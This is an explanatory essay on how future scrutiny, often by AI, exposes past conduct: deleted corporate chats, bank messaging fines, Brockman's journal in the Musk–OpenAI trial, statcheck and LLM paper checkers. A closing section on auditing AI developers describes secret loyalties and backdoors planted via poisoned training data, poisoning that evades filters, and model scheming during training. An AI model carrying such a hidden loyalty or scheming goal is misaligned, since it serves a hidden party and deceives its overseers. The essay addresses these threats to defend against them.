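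At first the judge only made Google pay the plaintiffs' legal costs for their complaint about the missing chats. He later approved a permissive adverse inference instruction, which told jurors they could assume the chats would have hurt Google's case. Edelman quotes the instruction in *Google Android Tying Confirmed Unlawful*. The jury found against Google in December 2023.

Two other federal judges criticised the same practice but imposed no penalty for it.

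| Case | Judge | View of the missing chats | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| App store | James Donato | Google meant to keep them out of the lawsuit | Legal costs, and jurors could assume the worst |
| Search | Amit Mehta | The failure to keep them might justify sanctions | A warning |
| Advertising technology | Leonie Brinkema | Google disregarded the rules on evidence | Criticism only |

Mehta saw no need for sanctions because other evidence proved the violation, which did not depend on Google's intent, according to PYMNTS. He warned that any company that leaves its employees to decide what to preserve "does so at its own risk".

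In the advertising case, the government filed a list of chats in which employees asked each other to turn the history off before discussing something sensitive. 404 Media's *Here's 22 Examples of Google Employees Trying to Avoid Creating Evidence* reprints them, including "pls turn off history". Enough of these requests survived to embarrass the company, although the sensitive conversations were gone. The government also argued that Google had waited months or even years to put many employees under a litigation hold, as Edelman describes in *Google Discovery Violations in United States v. Google (Ad Tech)*.

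It is hard to tell whether deleting chats helped Google. It lost all three cases, but nobody knows what the missing chats contained, and if nobody sues for lack of evidence, there is no ruling to study. Suppose, using invented numbers, that in one case out of ten the chats would raise a company's chance of losing from 50% to 90%. Routine deletion then lowers its average chance of losing by four percentage points. If an instruction like Donato's raises the chance of losing by ten points, deletion raises the overall chance of losing only if judges give that instruction in more than 40% of cases. If the company only has to pay some legal costs, deletion nearly always helps it. A company that expected most judges to act like Mehta and Brinkema would have little reason to save its chats.

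### Fines on banks for using private apps

American banks and brokers don't have the freedom that Donato described, because the law requires them to keep their business messages. An employee who arranges a deal on WhatsApp breaks this rule whatever the messages contain.

In December 2021 the securities arm of JPMorgan agreed to pay $200 million to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission over messages on personal phones. On a single day in September 2022, the two regulators announced more than $1.8 billion in fines against large banks and brokers. By late 2024 the SEC alone had charged more than 100 firms and imposed more than $2 billion in penalties.

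These cases avoid the difficulty that the judges had with Google. The regulator doesn't need to guess what the missing messages said, because failing to keep them is itself the offence. The fine falls mainly on the firm, though, so it deters individual bankers only if the firm passes some of it on to them. Like the count of positive tests in sport, the total amount of fines doesn't show whether bankers stopped using private apps or became more careful about hiding their use.

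Enforcement later became milder. In September 2024 the SEC charged the investment bank Qatalyst Partners but imposed no fine because the bank had reported its own violations. Two Republican commissioners were already questioning the campaign, and it seems to have slowed after the change of administration in January 2025. The SEC generally has five years to seek a fine, so a later administration could still fine banks for messages that go missing now.

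### What 100 practitioners reported

Google and the big banks have unusually many lawyers and regulators to worry about. Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues (2025) looked beyond such companies in *Accountability Capture*, surveying 100 people who manage, build or use algorithmic systems, for example in hiring or purchasing. They recruited 400 professionals with software experience through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and then invited those who had worked with such systems until 100 had responded. The respondents came from 21 countries, and most had five years of experience or less.

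Twenty-two per cent of respondents said employees had changed their behaviour after their organisation introduced record-keeping. Many of these changes were improvements. One respondent said colleagues had become more careful about recording customers' orders. But 23 respondents reported that employees had tried to resist or evade the record-keeping. In one organisation, people had altered data in bulk to meet their performance targets and changed it back after the audit. Another respondent thought some colleagues avoided the system simply because they weren't good with technology.

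Chappidi and colleagues also discuss "coffee badging", in which employees who have to come to the office swipe their card, stay briefly and leave. Amazon responded by counting only visits of at least two hours. An employer can change such a rule within months, but someone reviewing old records ten years later has only what people chose to enter at the time.

The 100 respondents were not a random sample. If they had been, the true share reporting resistance would probably lie between 15% and 31%. The survey has bigger problems than sample size. Respondents described what their colleagues did, so they would have missed successful evasion. Someone who remembered a single complaint would also count the same as someone whose whole office falsified its data. Nobody measured behaviour before and after the record-keeping began.

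The survey also contains little evidence about delayed review. Most organisations kept records to monitor system performance, and 47% used them to monitor or improve staff performance, which usually happens soon after the records are made. Only 18% of respondents agreed that later reuse of the data was a concern, so most apparently didn't worry much about future readers.

### A founder's journal in court

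Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, didn't expect any readers when he wrote in his private journal in 2017. He had kept it since 2010 to help him think through decisions. Elon Musk, who had given OpenAI $38 million in its early years, later sued Brockman and the chief executive, Sam Altman, accusing them of persuading him to fund a nonprofit and then turning it into a business. Musk's lawyers obtained hundreds of pages of the journal through discovery, according to Cohen in *The Secret Diary That Has Spilled Into the Musk vs. OpenAI Feud*.

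In January 2026 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers relied partly on Greg Brockman's journal when she sent Elon Musk's case against OpenAI to trial. In September 2017 Shivon Zilis, a go-between, had told Musk by email that Brockman wanted to continue with the nonprofit structure. Two months later Brockman wrote to himself that he and his colleagues couldn't say they were committed to the nonprofit. If they were "doing b-corp" (a for-profit company with a public mission) three months later, he wrote, "then it was a lie", as Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* (2026) reported. The judge wrote that the notes "could be read to suggest" that Brockman meant to deceive Musk, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Are diary entries of Greg Brockman for OpenAI Elon Musk's best evidence* (2026).

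OpenAI replied by publishing longer extracts in *The truth Elon left out* (2026). There, the same entry appears as part of a discussion about whether to give Musk a commitment he had asked for. OpenAI says that Brockman and his co-founder Ilya Sutskever never gave it, because it would have been dishonest to commit and then change course. On that reading, the line about a lie gives Brockman's reason for not making the commitment.

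Missing context changed the meaning of another quotation even more. Musk said in his filing that he had insisted that OpenAI remain "essentially [a] philanthropic endeavor". According to the notes of that call, he was asking how to move from a nonprofit to something philanthropic that was also "B-corp or C-corp or something". The filing omitted the part about becoming a company. OpenAI also chose which extracts to use. A model could read the entire journal and report the context of every quotation, but lawyers on either side will mostly ask it for passages that help their client.

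At the trial, Musk's lawyers spent much of two days on the journal. In one entry, Brockman asked himself what would take him to $1 billion. Brockman testified that having strangers read the journal was "very painful", but that it contained nothing he was ashamed of. Musk's own messages also became public, including a threat to make Brockman and Altman the most hated men in America.

In May 2026 the jury took about two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. Its verdict was advisory, but the judge adopted it and dismissed his claims, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). OpenAI avoided a legal penalty because of the limitation period, but Brockman's notes were already public. Semafor's *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* quotes its technology editor's view that "everybody lost".

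The plaintiffs in the copyright litigation learned of Brockman's journal from Musk's lawsuit, and the magistrate judge who ordered OpenAI to produce the chat logs then ordered it to hand over the journal too. Opponents in different cases may look for different things in the same pages.

### Whether AI companies changed their habits

Brockman testified that he stopped writing about OpenAI in his journal in 2023, but didn't say why. Musk first sued the following year, so Brockman can't have stopped because the journal was disclosed. Some people in the industry were baffled that he had kept one. On the *All-In* podcast, the investor David Sacks called it "discovery-maxxing".

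Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, came out of the OpenAI trial better than most, partly because he rarely puts his thoughts in writing. Fast Company Middle East's *The OpenAI lawsuit became a master class in what not to put in writing* says a phone call is often safer. But Nell Minow, a corporate governance expert quoted in the article, doubts that executives like Musk and Altman will become more careful. She also warns that too much caution can stifle honest debate inside a company and leave it with no record of what went wrong.

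Sarah Kreps of Cornell University suggests that executives should still write down their intentions, options and reasons, but leave out the snark and speculation. That is good advice for meeting minutes, but it wouldn't have helped Brockman much, because he kept his journal in order to speculate. Andy Grove, who ran the chipmaker Intel, filled notebooks for the same purpose. An executive who stops keeping such notes to protect against future lawsuits may make worse decisions.

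Musk's AI company, xAI, may have gone furthest in avoiding records. In a court brief, OpenAI (2026) alleged that xAI's staff did most of their business on Signal and later XChat, which can both delete messages automatically. OpenAI also alleged that Musk's own messages were set to disappear within a week, and that the more sensitive a message was, the sooner it disappeared. The main evidence is a sworn statement by xAI's former chief financial officer, who worked there for about four months in 2025 and now works for OpenAI. He said xAI used email much less than any other company in his 25-year career.

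xAI denied the allegation on the grounds that it wasn't aware of any such messages. OpenAI pointed out that nobody would be aware of them after they had disappeared. These are one side's claims in a lawsuit that xAI itself brought over Apple's use of ChatGPT, and that was still continuing against OpenAI in September, as Constantin (2026) reported in *xAI dismisses its Apple claims, with no terms disclosed*. They have some support from an earlier case, in which a Delaware court found in 2022 that people close to Musk had probably let relevant Signal messages delete themselves. If OpenAI is right, xAI was avoiding records before anyone outside the lawsuit had heard of Brockman's journal.

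OpenAI faces a similar accusation. Apple is suing it over trade secrets and says that an engineer who had moved to OpenAI sent a colleague instructions for destroying evidence, which she agreed to follow. Apple says it found the exchange on the engineer's old company laptop. OpenAI says the engineer opened Apple's files only to help former colleagues at Apple, according to Claims Journal's *Apple Accuses OpenAI of Destroying Evidence in Exchange of Barbs* (2026). If Apple is right, the instructions survived as evidence, as did the requests at Google to turn off chat history.

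None of this establishes a trend. A researcher could look for one by comparing how many emails and chats per employee AI companies hand over in lawsuits covering the years before and after 2026. But a fall could also mean that staff were talking more in meetings.

### Recording every meeting

Haber (2026), in *Everything is Recorded Now*, argues that companies have started to record most work discussions by default so that AI systems can learn how the business really operates. A new employee learns this by sitting in on meetings, and an AI system can sit in on all of them. Haber says OpenAI now records essentially everything and sends AI agents to meetings that its senior leaders can't attend.

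Recordings also help executives monitor their staff. As AI lets each employee build more, managers have a harder time knowing what is going on, and an AI system in every meeting could flag what matters. If companies also recorded calls, the purchasing manager would lose the main way to avoid leaving a record.

Haber works at Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in business software, and describes voice recording as a large commercial opportunity. The essay gives no figures on how many companies record their meetings or whether they do better as a result. In June 2026 Haber bet that recording meetings would be far less controversial within six months. He admits that people at large companies tend to respond by asking whether he has ever been sued.

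Haber expects companies to exempt legal and personnel meetings from recording, and people to abuse the exemption. Wrongdoers could then talk in exempt meetings, but this would be conspicuous, since a model could list every meeting marked private and who attended. Honest employees would have more reason to worry about the recorded meetings. An engineer who hesitates to put a safety warning in an email can still mention it to a colleague in the corridor, but may say nothing in a meeting that the company stores forever. Nobody seems to have measured how recording affects what people say in company meetings. The closest evidence comes from the Federal Reserve, where policymakers asked fewer questions after they learned that transcripts of their meetings existed.

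### Encrypted messages and future readers

People who want to avoid leaving written records often use apps such as Signal, which encrypt each message so that only the sender's and recipient's devices can read it. If both devices delete the message, no readable copy remains. But the encrypted version travelled over the internet, and anyone who copied it on the way can store it until they find a way to decrypt it. Security experts call this "harvest now, decrypt later".

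An encrypted message stored today may be decrypted later because of how two devices agree on a key. They send each other numbers that an eavesdropper can also see, and each device combines them with its own secret number to calculate the same key. To find the key from the visible numbers alone, the eavesdropper would have to solve a mathematical problem that takes today's computers far too long. An eavesdropper who stores both the numbers and the message can try again years later with a quantum computer or better mathematics.

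The cryptographer Michele Mosca uses a simple inequality to describe who should worry. Let x be the number of years a message has to stay secret, y the number of years until the sender switches to stronger encryption, and z the number of years until someone can break the current kind. Some messages will be exposed while they still matter if

x + y > z

Suppose an executive's messages could do damage for ten years after they are sent, and the company will replace its encryption in two years. Messages sent just before the change could do damage until year twelve, so the company has a problem if anyone can break the old encryption before then.

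In December 2026, z began to look smaller when Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, while testing unreleased models (Anthropic, 2026). The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and "have always existed", so old encrypted messages may be vulnerable too, and in this respect they resemble the athletes' frozen samples.

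Anthropic and OpenAI say the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and don't affect the newer US standards for post-quantum cryptography, which rely on different mathematics. They name no algorithms and are withholding their methods. They also don't discuss stored messages, so outsiders can't tell whether the findings would ever help someone read an old Signal chat.

Both companies plan to switch their own systems to the newer standards by mid-2027, several years earlier than they had intended. Amazon, Apple, Google and three other companies joined them in supporting a faster switch, according to Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026). The switch protects only messages sent after it, because nobody can re-encrypt a copy already in someone else's archive. Signal began adding post-quantum protection in 2023, so its older messages are probably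 at greater risk than its newer ones.

Later decryption also requires someone to have copied the right traffic when it was sent. Intelligence agencies can do that on a large scale, so diplomats, dissidents and senior staff at AI companies have some reason for concern. An opposing lawyer can't, so for the purchasing manager the greater risk is that the supplier takes a screenshot.

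## Published papers and old code checked again by machines

An executive can avoid leaving a written record by phoning, but researchers have to publish to get jobs and grants. Anyone can check their papers for decades afterwards, though few people do, because checking someone else's calculations is slow and earns little credit. In 2016 a program checked the calculations in a large part of the psychology literature.

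### How statcheck works

The program, statcheck, recalculates the statistics that psychologists report. A typical result looks like this:

t(28) = 2.0, p < .05

The 2.0 is the test statistic, which measures the size of an effect against the random variation in the data. The 28, called the degrees of freedom, depends on the number of participants. The p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if there were no real effect. Researchers usually call a result "significant" if p is below .05. The test statistic and degrees of freedom determine p, so a program can check it without the data.

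Here statcheck gets p = .055 but accepts the reported result, because the author may have rounded the 2.0 from anything between 1.95 and 2.05, which would put p between .0498 and .0613. It reports an inconsistency only when rounding can't explain the difference, and a gross inconsistency when the correct p-value would also change whether the result is significant.

Nuijten, Hartgerink and colleagues (2015), in *The prevalence of statistical reporting errors in psychology (1985–2013)*, ran statcheck on 30,717 articles from eight journals. Among the articles with results it could read, half had at least one inconsistency and about one in eight had a gross one. The researchers also ran it on 49 articles that colleagues had already checked by hand. It read about two-thirds of the results and flagged 56 of them. Eleven of those were correct but had p-values adjusted for multiple tests, which statcheck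 can't recognise, so about a fifth of its flags were false positives.

### Reports on 50,000 papers

In August 2016 Chris Hartgerink, a doctoral student at Tilburg University, began posting reports from the program statcheck on more than 50,000 psychology papers to PubPeer, a website where people comment on published research. The authors got an email even if the program found nothing wrong, according to Retraction Watch's *Here’s why more than 50,000 psychology studies are about to have PubPeer*.

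Motherboard reported that some authors proudly shared their clean reports on Twitter. Dorothy Bishop, a psychologist at Oxford, was irritated to hear about one of her papers in which the program had found no errors, though another did need a correction. She said she would be fine with a checker that was right 99% of the time, but not one that was right 90% of the time, because too many people would then spend time rechecking good papers.

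The German Psychological Society's *Statcheck scans full-text articles for statistical errors* (2016) objected that Statcheck's reports were published before authors could verify or comment on them. By the time someone showed a flag was wrong, the author's reputation had already suffered. A Guardian article excerpted in *Sunday Long Read Data Detectives* (2017) suggested that many psychologists felt accused of impropriety, not just bad arithmetic.

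Nuijten, Hartgerink and the other developers replied in *Response to Statement by the Executive Board of the German Psychological Society* (2016) that they had written to authors directly about errors, but that this had never led to a documented correction. In a separate letter, Hartgerink (2016) admitted that his version of the program had misread one kind of test in 151 papers, and said he was rescanning everything. He also mentioned a team that had found two real errors in its paper because of a report, which one member called a "great service".

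A commenter on Retraction Watch pointed out that the program flagged papers whose authors had properly corrected their p-values and passed papers whose authors should have done so but hadn't. Another thought that reporting on so many papers would help researchers who had written really bad ones go unnoticed.

### Whether authors make fewer errors when they expect the check

Authors could respond to Hartgerink's reports only by correcting papers they had already published, but those who know about a check in advance can fix their mistakes first. Nuijten and Wicherts (2024), in *Implementing statcheck during peer review is related to a steep decline*, compared two journals that had made statcheck part of peer review (*Psychological Science* and the *Journal of Experimental Social Psychology*) with two similar journals that hadn't (the *Journal of Experimental Psychology: General* and the *Journal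 of Personality and Social Psychology*).

The study covered more than 7,000 articles and 147,000 results, and the researchers had registered their analysis in advance. Inconsistencies fell "considerably" more steeply in the journals that used statcheck, and so did errors that changed whether a result was significant.

The comparison uses odds, the chance of an error divided by the chance of no error. If errors fell from 10% of results to 4% in the statcheck journals and from 10% to 8% in the others, the odds would fall to 0.375 of their earlier level in the first group and to 0.78 in the second. Dividing 0.375 by 0.78 gives 0.48, so on these invented numbers statcheck would have roughly halved the odds of an error.

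The journals weren't assigned at random, and editors who adopt statcheck may also be stricter in other ways. More importantly for delayed review, the study looked at published articles, so it can't separate authors who took more care because they expected the check from those who made the usual mistakes and corrected them when an editor asked. PsychOpen, a non-profit publisher, has run statcheck on accepted articles since 2017 and asks authors to fix what it finds. *Verifying the accuracy of statistical significance testing in Campbell Collaboration systematic reviews* suggests, as a guess, that knowing about the check may be enough to make authors careful. Running statcheck on first submissions, before editors ask for corrections, would test this.

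Authors could also avoid the check by putting results in tables, most of which the program can't read, or by putting another number between the test statistic and the p-value, which makes the program skip the result. Nobody seems to have looked at whether authors in the statcheck journals started using these methods more often. If they did, some of the apparent improvement would not be real.

### Language models that check whole papers

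Language models can check much more than p-values. In *To Err Is Human* (2025), Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues used GPT-5 to look for objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas and miscalculated tables, in 2,500 papers from two leading AI conferences and a journal. One copy of the model listed possible mistakes, and a second removed those it classified as false alarms. This left an average of 4.66 possible mistakes per paper, and only 19 papers had none. One paper gave the size of a dataset as 30 million pairs when it contained about 0.3 million.

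The researchers checked 316 of these flags themselves and confirmed 263, or 83%. They also planted 90 mistakes in copies of their own papers, and the checker found 60% of them. If both rates held everywhere, the average paper would contain about 4.66 × 0.83 / 0.6, or 6.5 mistakes. This estimate is rough because planted mistakes may be easier or harder to find than natural ones.

Most of the mistakes were minor. The human reviewers thought 86 of the 263 might matter to a reader, and the model picked out 62 of those. At 83% precision, the average paper gets nearly one false flag, so even a flawless paper would probably get one now and then. Such flags weaken the incentive to be careful, as they do for innocent managers in the email example.

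In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system caught 71 and the worst 30. Together the systems caught 93, because they tended to find different errors. The seven they all missed were places where Litvak had deleted information. This is discouraging for anyone hoping to catch misconduct, since leaving out an inconvenient result is an easy way to mislead readers. Litvak didn't measure false positives.

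### Invented citations

Authors who write with AI sometimes cite works that the model made up. An invented reference is about the easiest error in a paper for a later reader to find, and it looks very bad. If the prospect of machine checking made authors careful, invented references should be getting rarer.

Fabricated references are becoming more common in published papers. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) describes a study in *The Lancet* that found a fabricated reference in one of every 2,828 biomedical papers in 2023, one in 458 in 2025, and one in 277 in early 2026. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) found nearly 300 papers with fabricated references at three language-processing conferences in 2024 and 2025, half of them at the most recent conference. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) found that the increase came mostly from papers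 with a few fabricated references each. Papers by one author or a small team had more of them than papers by large teams.

Most of these authors probably didn't know that the references were false, so the threat of exposure can't make them stop inventing references. It could make them look each one up, which takes a minute, but so far too few have done so. Many may not expect anyone to check.

Automated searches for invented references produce many doubtful cases. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) started with 464 suspect references in papers on computing education and confirmed 30 as invented. The researchers counted only those they could prove were invented, so some of the others may be too.

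### Mathematicians who check before they publish

*Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?* (Castillo-Ramirez, 2026) describes using AI to check a few dozen published papers. The AI flagged mistakes in five, and all five were real. One was in Castillo-Ramirez's own 2023 paper, and a former student had already noticed it. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) reports an AI audit of 50 theorems from that journal, which is among the most selective in mathematics. Seven were false as printed because their papers had left out an assumption, usually a trivial one.

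When a model flags an error in a proof, the error is often quick to verify. If the model gives a case in which a lemma fails, a mathematician can confirm it in minutes, whereas checking the whole proof could take weeks. There is no similarly quick way to confirm that an email that looks like a bribe is one.

The best evidence that authors have changed their habits comes from a study by the benchmarking group MathArena. The group used GPT-6.1 Sol to search for counterexamples to the main theorems of papers on arXiv, the website where mathematicians post papers before peer review. Tim Gehrunger, one of the researchers, summarises the study in *AI reviews are the new normal* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026).

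| Worst problem found | January 2025 to July 2026 (656 papers) | August and September 2026 (137 papers) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36% | 61% |
| Wording that is literally false but clear in intent | 28% | 22% |
| Error with a simple repair | 30% | 16% |
| Error in a central claim | 6% | 1.5% |

The last figure represents only two papers, so the drop in serious errors is uncertain. The rise in papers with no problem at all is much too large to be luck. Gehrunger thinks this is probably because authors now run an AI check and fix what it finds before posting, as many colleagues have told him they do. He says the checker may also be missing more errors, because recent papers contain more AI-written mathematics and a model may be worse at finding errors in arguments like its own.

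If the first explanation is right, these authors resemble the newer Federal Reserve officials, who seem to have prepared more once they expected readers. But mathematicians have a more immediate reason to check their work, since nobody wants to post a false theorem. The study can't measure how much the fear that somebody else's model will find an error adds to this.

An AI check that finds no errors is also weak evidence that a proof is correct. In *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026), two AI checkers each missed about 40% of the errors that authors had later corrected, even with eight attempts per paper. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes an AI-assisted proof that passed three reviews by ChatGPT and OpenAI's coding agent Codex before another system, OSVerify, found an error that invalidated it. OSVerify also found a significant mistake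 in each of eleven preprints that OpenAI had released. Experts confirmed the mistakes, though the main conclusions still held. In *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026), experts confirmed 26 of the 29 errors that an AI judge had flagged in AI-written proofs.

| Checker | Material | Flags confirmed by people |
|---|---|---|
| statcheck | 49 psychology papers | 45 of 56 (80%) |
| GPT-5 | 60 AI papers | 263 of 316 (83%) |
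| AI judge | AI-written proofs | 26 of 29 (90%) |
| Castillo-Ramirez's checks | A few dozen mathematics papers | 5 of 5 |
| Search for invented references | Computing education papers | 30 of 464 (6%) |

Journals and conferences have also started to use such checks. *FLAWS* (2025) notes that AAAI 2026, a large AI conference, added AI-written reviews alongside the human ones. Castillo-Ramirez would like journals to offer a check at submission and have referees look at any concrete objection it raises. Errors in published papers are harder to deal with, because journals rarely publish corrections.

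### Old software

Some proofs depend on a computer program, which later readers can audit too. For *Computer-assisted Proof Under Audit*, Zheng (2026) used AI to help examine the code behind a proof published in 2025 and confirmed each problem by hand or with an exact calculation. The audit found 11 defects that affected the proof, so the published code doesn't establish the theorem, though the theorem may well be true.

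A flaw in widely used software can do more harm than an error in a paper, because attackers may find it first. In October 2026 the developers of PHP, a programming language used by an estimated 70% of websites, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws. Security researchers had reported the flaws after audits using OpenAI and Google models, according to The Next Web. News of the flaws leaked early, and the BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation were among those that temporarily limited access to their sites, TechTarget reported. Five days after the fixes came out, the only successful attacks SC Media UK knew of were on a researcher's decoy servers.

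In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to its model Claude Mythos Preview, citing a leap in hacking ability, and gave it to selected organisations so that they could secure their own software. In June the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence and found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the earlier trend. It was less sure that the model was much better in practice at finding flaws, which is the ability that matters for an audit of old code.

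Programmers have less to fear from such audits than the purchasing manager does from a review of old emails. Hardly anyone punishes a volunteer for a careless line of code written years ago, so the penalty in the deterrence formula is close to zero, and most of the harm falls on users. Maintainers might still audit each new version before release, as mathematicians now do with papers. They might also stop publishing their code so that attackers' models can't read it. That would restore some practical obscurity, but it would also prevent researchers from reading the code and reporting flaws.

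Nobody seems to have measured whether maintainers are doing either. Counting the flaws they fix wouldn't show this, because better models find more flaws even if programmers write fewer. A researcher could instead compare how many public projects became private before and after April 2026, and ask the maintainers why.

### Telling errors from misconduct

In the Association for Psychological Science's *The Integrity of Psychological Research*, Nuijten compares an inconsistent result to the sum "2 plus 4 equals 5", where any of the three numbers could be wrong. Suppose a paper reports F(2, 56) = 1.203, p < .001. The correct p-value for that F-test is about .31, so the author seems to have reported a non-significant result as significant. But if the author meant to type 12.03, the p-value is right and the only error is a misplaced decimal point.

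Nuijten is more suspicious of some errors that look trivial, such as a p-value of .06 reported as below .05, because an author may have rounded it down to get published. About a fifth of psychologists in one survey admitted to doing this. Nuijten and colleagues found gross inconsistencies in 1.56% of results reported as significant, but in only 0.97% of those reported as non-significant. Deliberate rounding could explain the difference, but so could honest authors who double-check only disappointing results, or journals that prefer to publish significant ones.

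A reviewer might look for authors whose errors all favour their own conclusions. If honest errors were equally likely to help or hurt an author's conclusions, the chance that all five of an author's errors would help is 1 in 32, or about 3%. But if honest authors catch more of the errors that hurt their conclusions, so that 70% of the remaining ones help, the chance is 0.7⁵, or about 17%. At that rate, about 170 of every 1,000 honest authors with five errors each would look like cheats, so the pattern is a reason to ask for an author's data but not to accuse the author of cheating.

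*K2-Horizon* (2026) notes that language models tend to confuse important mathematical errors with harmless typos, because either can involve only a couple of symbols. Judging intent is harder still, and usually requires drafts, data or emails that the paper doesn't contain.

People who want to damage a rival may not care whether a mistake was dishonest. In January 2024 Claudine Gay resigned as president of Harvard after accusations of plagiarism and a campaign against her in which the investor Bill Ackman was prominent. Business Insider then reported that Ackman's wife, Neri Oxman, a former professor at MIT, had copied passages in her dissertation without proper attribution. Ackman announced on X that he would have the work of MIT's entire faculty, president and board checked for plagiarism. He argued that hardly any academic's writing could survive an AI search for missing quotation marks.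 He doesn't seem to have published any results. If he was right, such a search would reveal little about who is dishonest, but it would give anyone with a grudge something to use against almost any academic.

Researchers who fear machine checks can't easily stop publishing, but they can share less data and code with each paper, which leaves a checker less to find. An early study found more reporting errors in papers whose authors refused to share their data, though three larger studies found no such link. It would help if correcting an honest error did an author little harm. Castillo-Ramirez proposes a public record for each paper that lists reported mistakes and shows whether anyone has confirmed or fixed them, so that readers wouldn't mistake an unchecked report for a confirmed error.

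Security researchers who find a flaw in software usually tell its maintainers privately and publish after a deadline, often 90 days. Doing the same with errors in papers would be a compromise between the German psychologists, who wanted to see the reports first, and the statcheck developers, whose private letters had achieved nothing. An author with three months' notice could correct a real mistake or explain why a reported one was not a mistake, and would have a reason to reply because the report would be published either way.

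## Plans to let later AI audit today's AI developers

AI developers keep most of their training data, test results and early versions of their models private, so a better model in 2029 will be able to check how a company trained a model in 2027 only if the company has kept the evidence. Under a proposal called future auditing, companies would save checkpoints, which are copies of a model's weights (the numbers that determine what it does) at different points in its training, along with records that nobody can change without leaving a trace. Later, a more capable model that outsiders have reason to trust would examine both.

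The idea resembles storing athletes' samples for later testing, but nobody seems to have carried out such an audit, so all the evidence on whether it would deter misconduct is indirect.

### What a later audit would look for

A secret loyalty is a hidden disposition, trained into an AI model, to advance one person's or group's interests. In *AI Integrity*, a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) contrast it with a simple backdoor, which makes a model misbehave only when it sees a trigger such as a code word. A capable model with a secret loyalty would need no trigger and could look for chances to help whoever it served. Banerjee and Aarne thought that the models of the time weren't capable enough to do this, but that later ones might be.

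*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* raises particular concern about executives, who can often override security controls, explain unusual access as a business need and influence internal reviews. Junior researchers are also a risk because they handle the data and weights directly. The attack may be small. In Anthropic research that the paper cites, 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models of very different sizes. The paper argues that public scrutiny and market pressure might deal with a loyalty that a company admits to, but that finding a secret one takes technical work.

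A later audit could also uncover broken safety commitments. A company might promise to run certain tests before each release and then skip them to meet a deadline. Or it might tell a regulator that no model had tried to evade monitoring when its staff knew one had. These three kinds of misconduct leave different evidence.

| Misconduct | Main evidence | Can staff avoid leaving it? |
|---|---|---|
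| Secret loyalty | Training data, checkpoints and the model itself | Hardly, because the loyalty has to be in the model |
| Broken safety commitment | Test results and training logs | Partly, by not running the test |
| False statement to a regulator | Messages that show what staff knew | Often, by talking instead of writing |

Future auditing therefore works best against secret loyalties. An executive can arrange a secret loyalty by phone, as the purchasing manager arranged the holiday, but somebody still has to train the model, and training usually leaves records.

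### A model trained in 2027 and audited in 2029

Suppose an executive has an engineer slip a few hundred documents into a model's training data in 2027, so that the model secretly favours the executive's interests. The company's tests don't detect this, and it releases the model. In 2029 a much better model reads all the training data, questions each checkpoint and finds that the favouritism began just after the first model was trained on those documents. Investigators then ask who added them.

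Keeping only the finished model might not be enough for a later audit. In experiments with deliberately poisoned models, auditors who could only question the finished model rarely detected a secret loyalty, even when they knew whom the model might favour. Monitoring the training data worked better, though it became less precise as the poisoned share of the data fell from 12.5% to about 3%.

Some poisoned data is hard to recognise even with full access. Banerjee and Aarne describe an attack in which a language model failed to filter out the poisoned examples although the researchers had told it exactly how the attack worked. In another attack, neither the trigger nor the bad behaviour appeared in the data. An auditor in 2029 might do better, but this is not guaranteed.

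Checkpoints help because a model's behaviour may be easier to read partway through training. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, argues this about scheming, where a model secretly pursues goals its developer didn't intend. A model that is still learning to game its training will probably write out some of its reasoning, but a finished model may no longer need to. Apollo Research is very uncertain about this but puts the chance at roughly 50% or more. Its argument is about goals that arise by accident, but the same checkpoints would also be useful for finding a loyalty that somebody had planted.

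Companies also retire models quickly. Ku and Siddiqui (2026), in *Verification-Time Dependency on a Disappearing Evaluator*, report a median life of 16.4 months among 22 retired models. Auditors couldn't rely on testing a retired model's replacement, because it may behave differently. When Ku and Siddiqui compared one model with the replacement its host recommended, the two disagreed on whether to approve or decline 19 of 50 cases, though the settings also differed. A company can keep a model after retiring it, and in November 2025 Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of its released models for at least as long as the company exists.

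### How to show that the records are genuine

A company that had planted a loyalty could hand the auditor a clean set of files. Most ideas for preventing this go back to Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, which proposes a way for governments to check that nobody is breaking agreed rules on large training runs. (Chinchilla is a language model from DeepMind.)

In Shavit's scheme, AI chips occasionally save a snapshot of the weights in their memory, at random times so that the developer can't swap in false ones beforehand. The chip also records a hash of the snapshot. A hash is a short fingerprint that a program calculates from a file, and changing the file even slightly gives a completely different one. Meanwhile, the developer keeps a training transcript for each model

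T = {M, D, W}

where M is the settings, including the random starting point, D is the training data in the order the model saw it, and W is a series of checkpoints. An inspector who finds a snapshot's hash on a chip can demand the transcript that produced it.

Repeating the whole training run would cost as much as the original, so the inspector repeats only parts of it. Starting from one checkpoint, the inspector trains on the recorded data for k steps and compares the result with the next checkpoint. The segment passes if

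‖Wᵢ₊ₖ − W′ᵢ₊ₖ‖ < ε

where W is the developer's checkpoint, W′ is the inspector's, and ε is a small tolerance. Shavit adapted this test from earlier work on "proof of learning", which lets people prove that they trained a model themselves.

The tolerance is necessary because two honest training runs never match exactly. Chips round off their results, so adding the same numbers in a different order gives slightly different totals, and the differences compound over millions of steps. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) points out that nobody can therefore check a large model simply by retraining it and comparing hashes.

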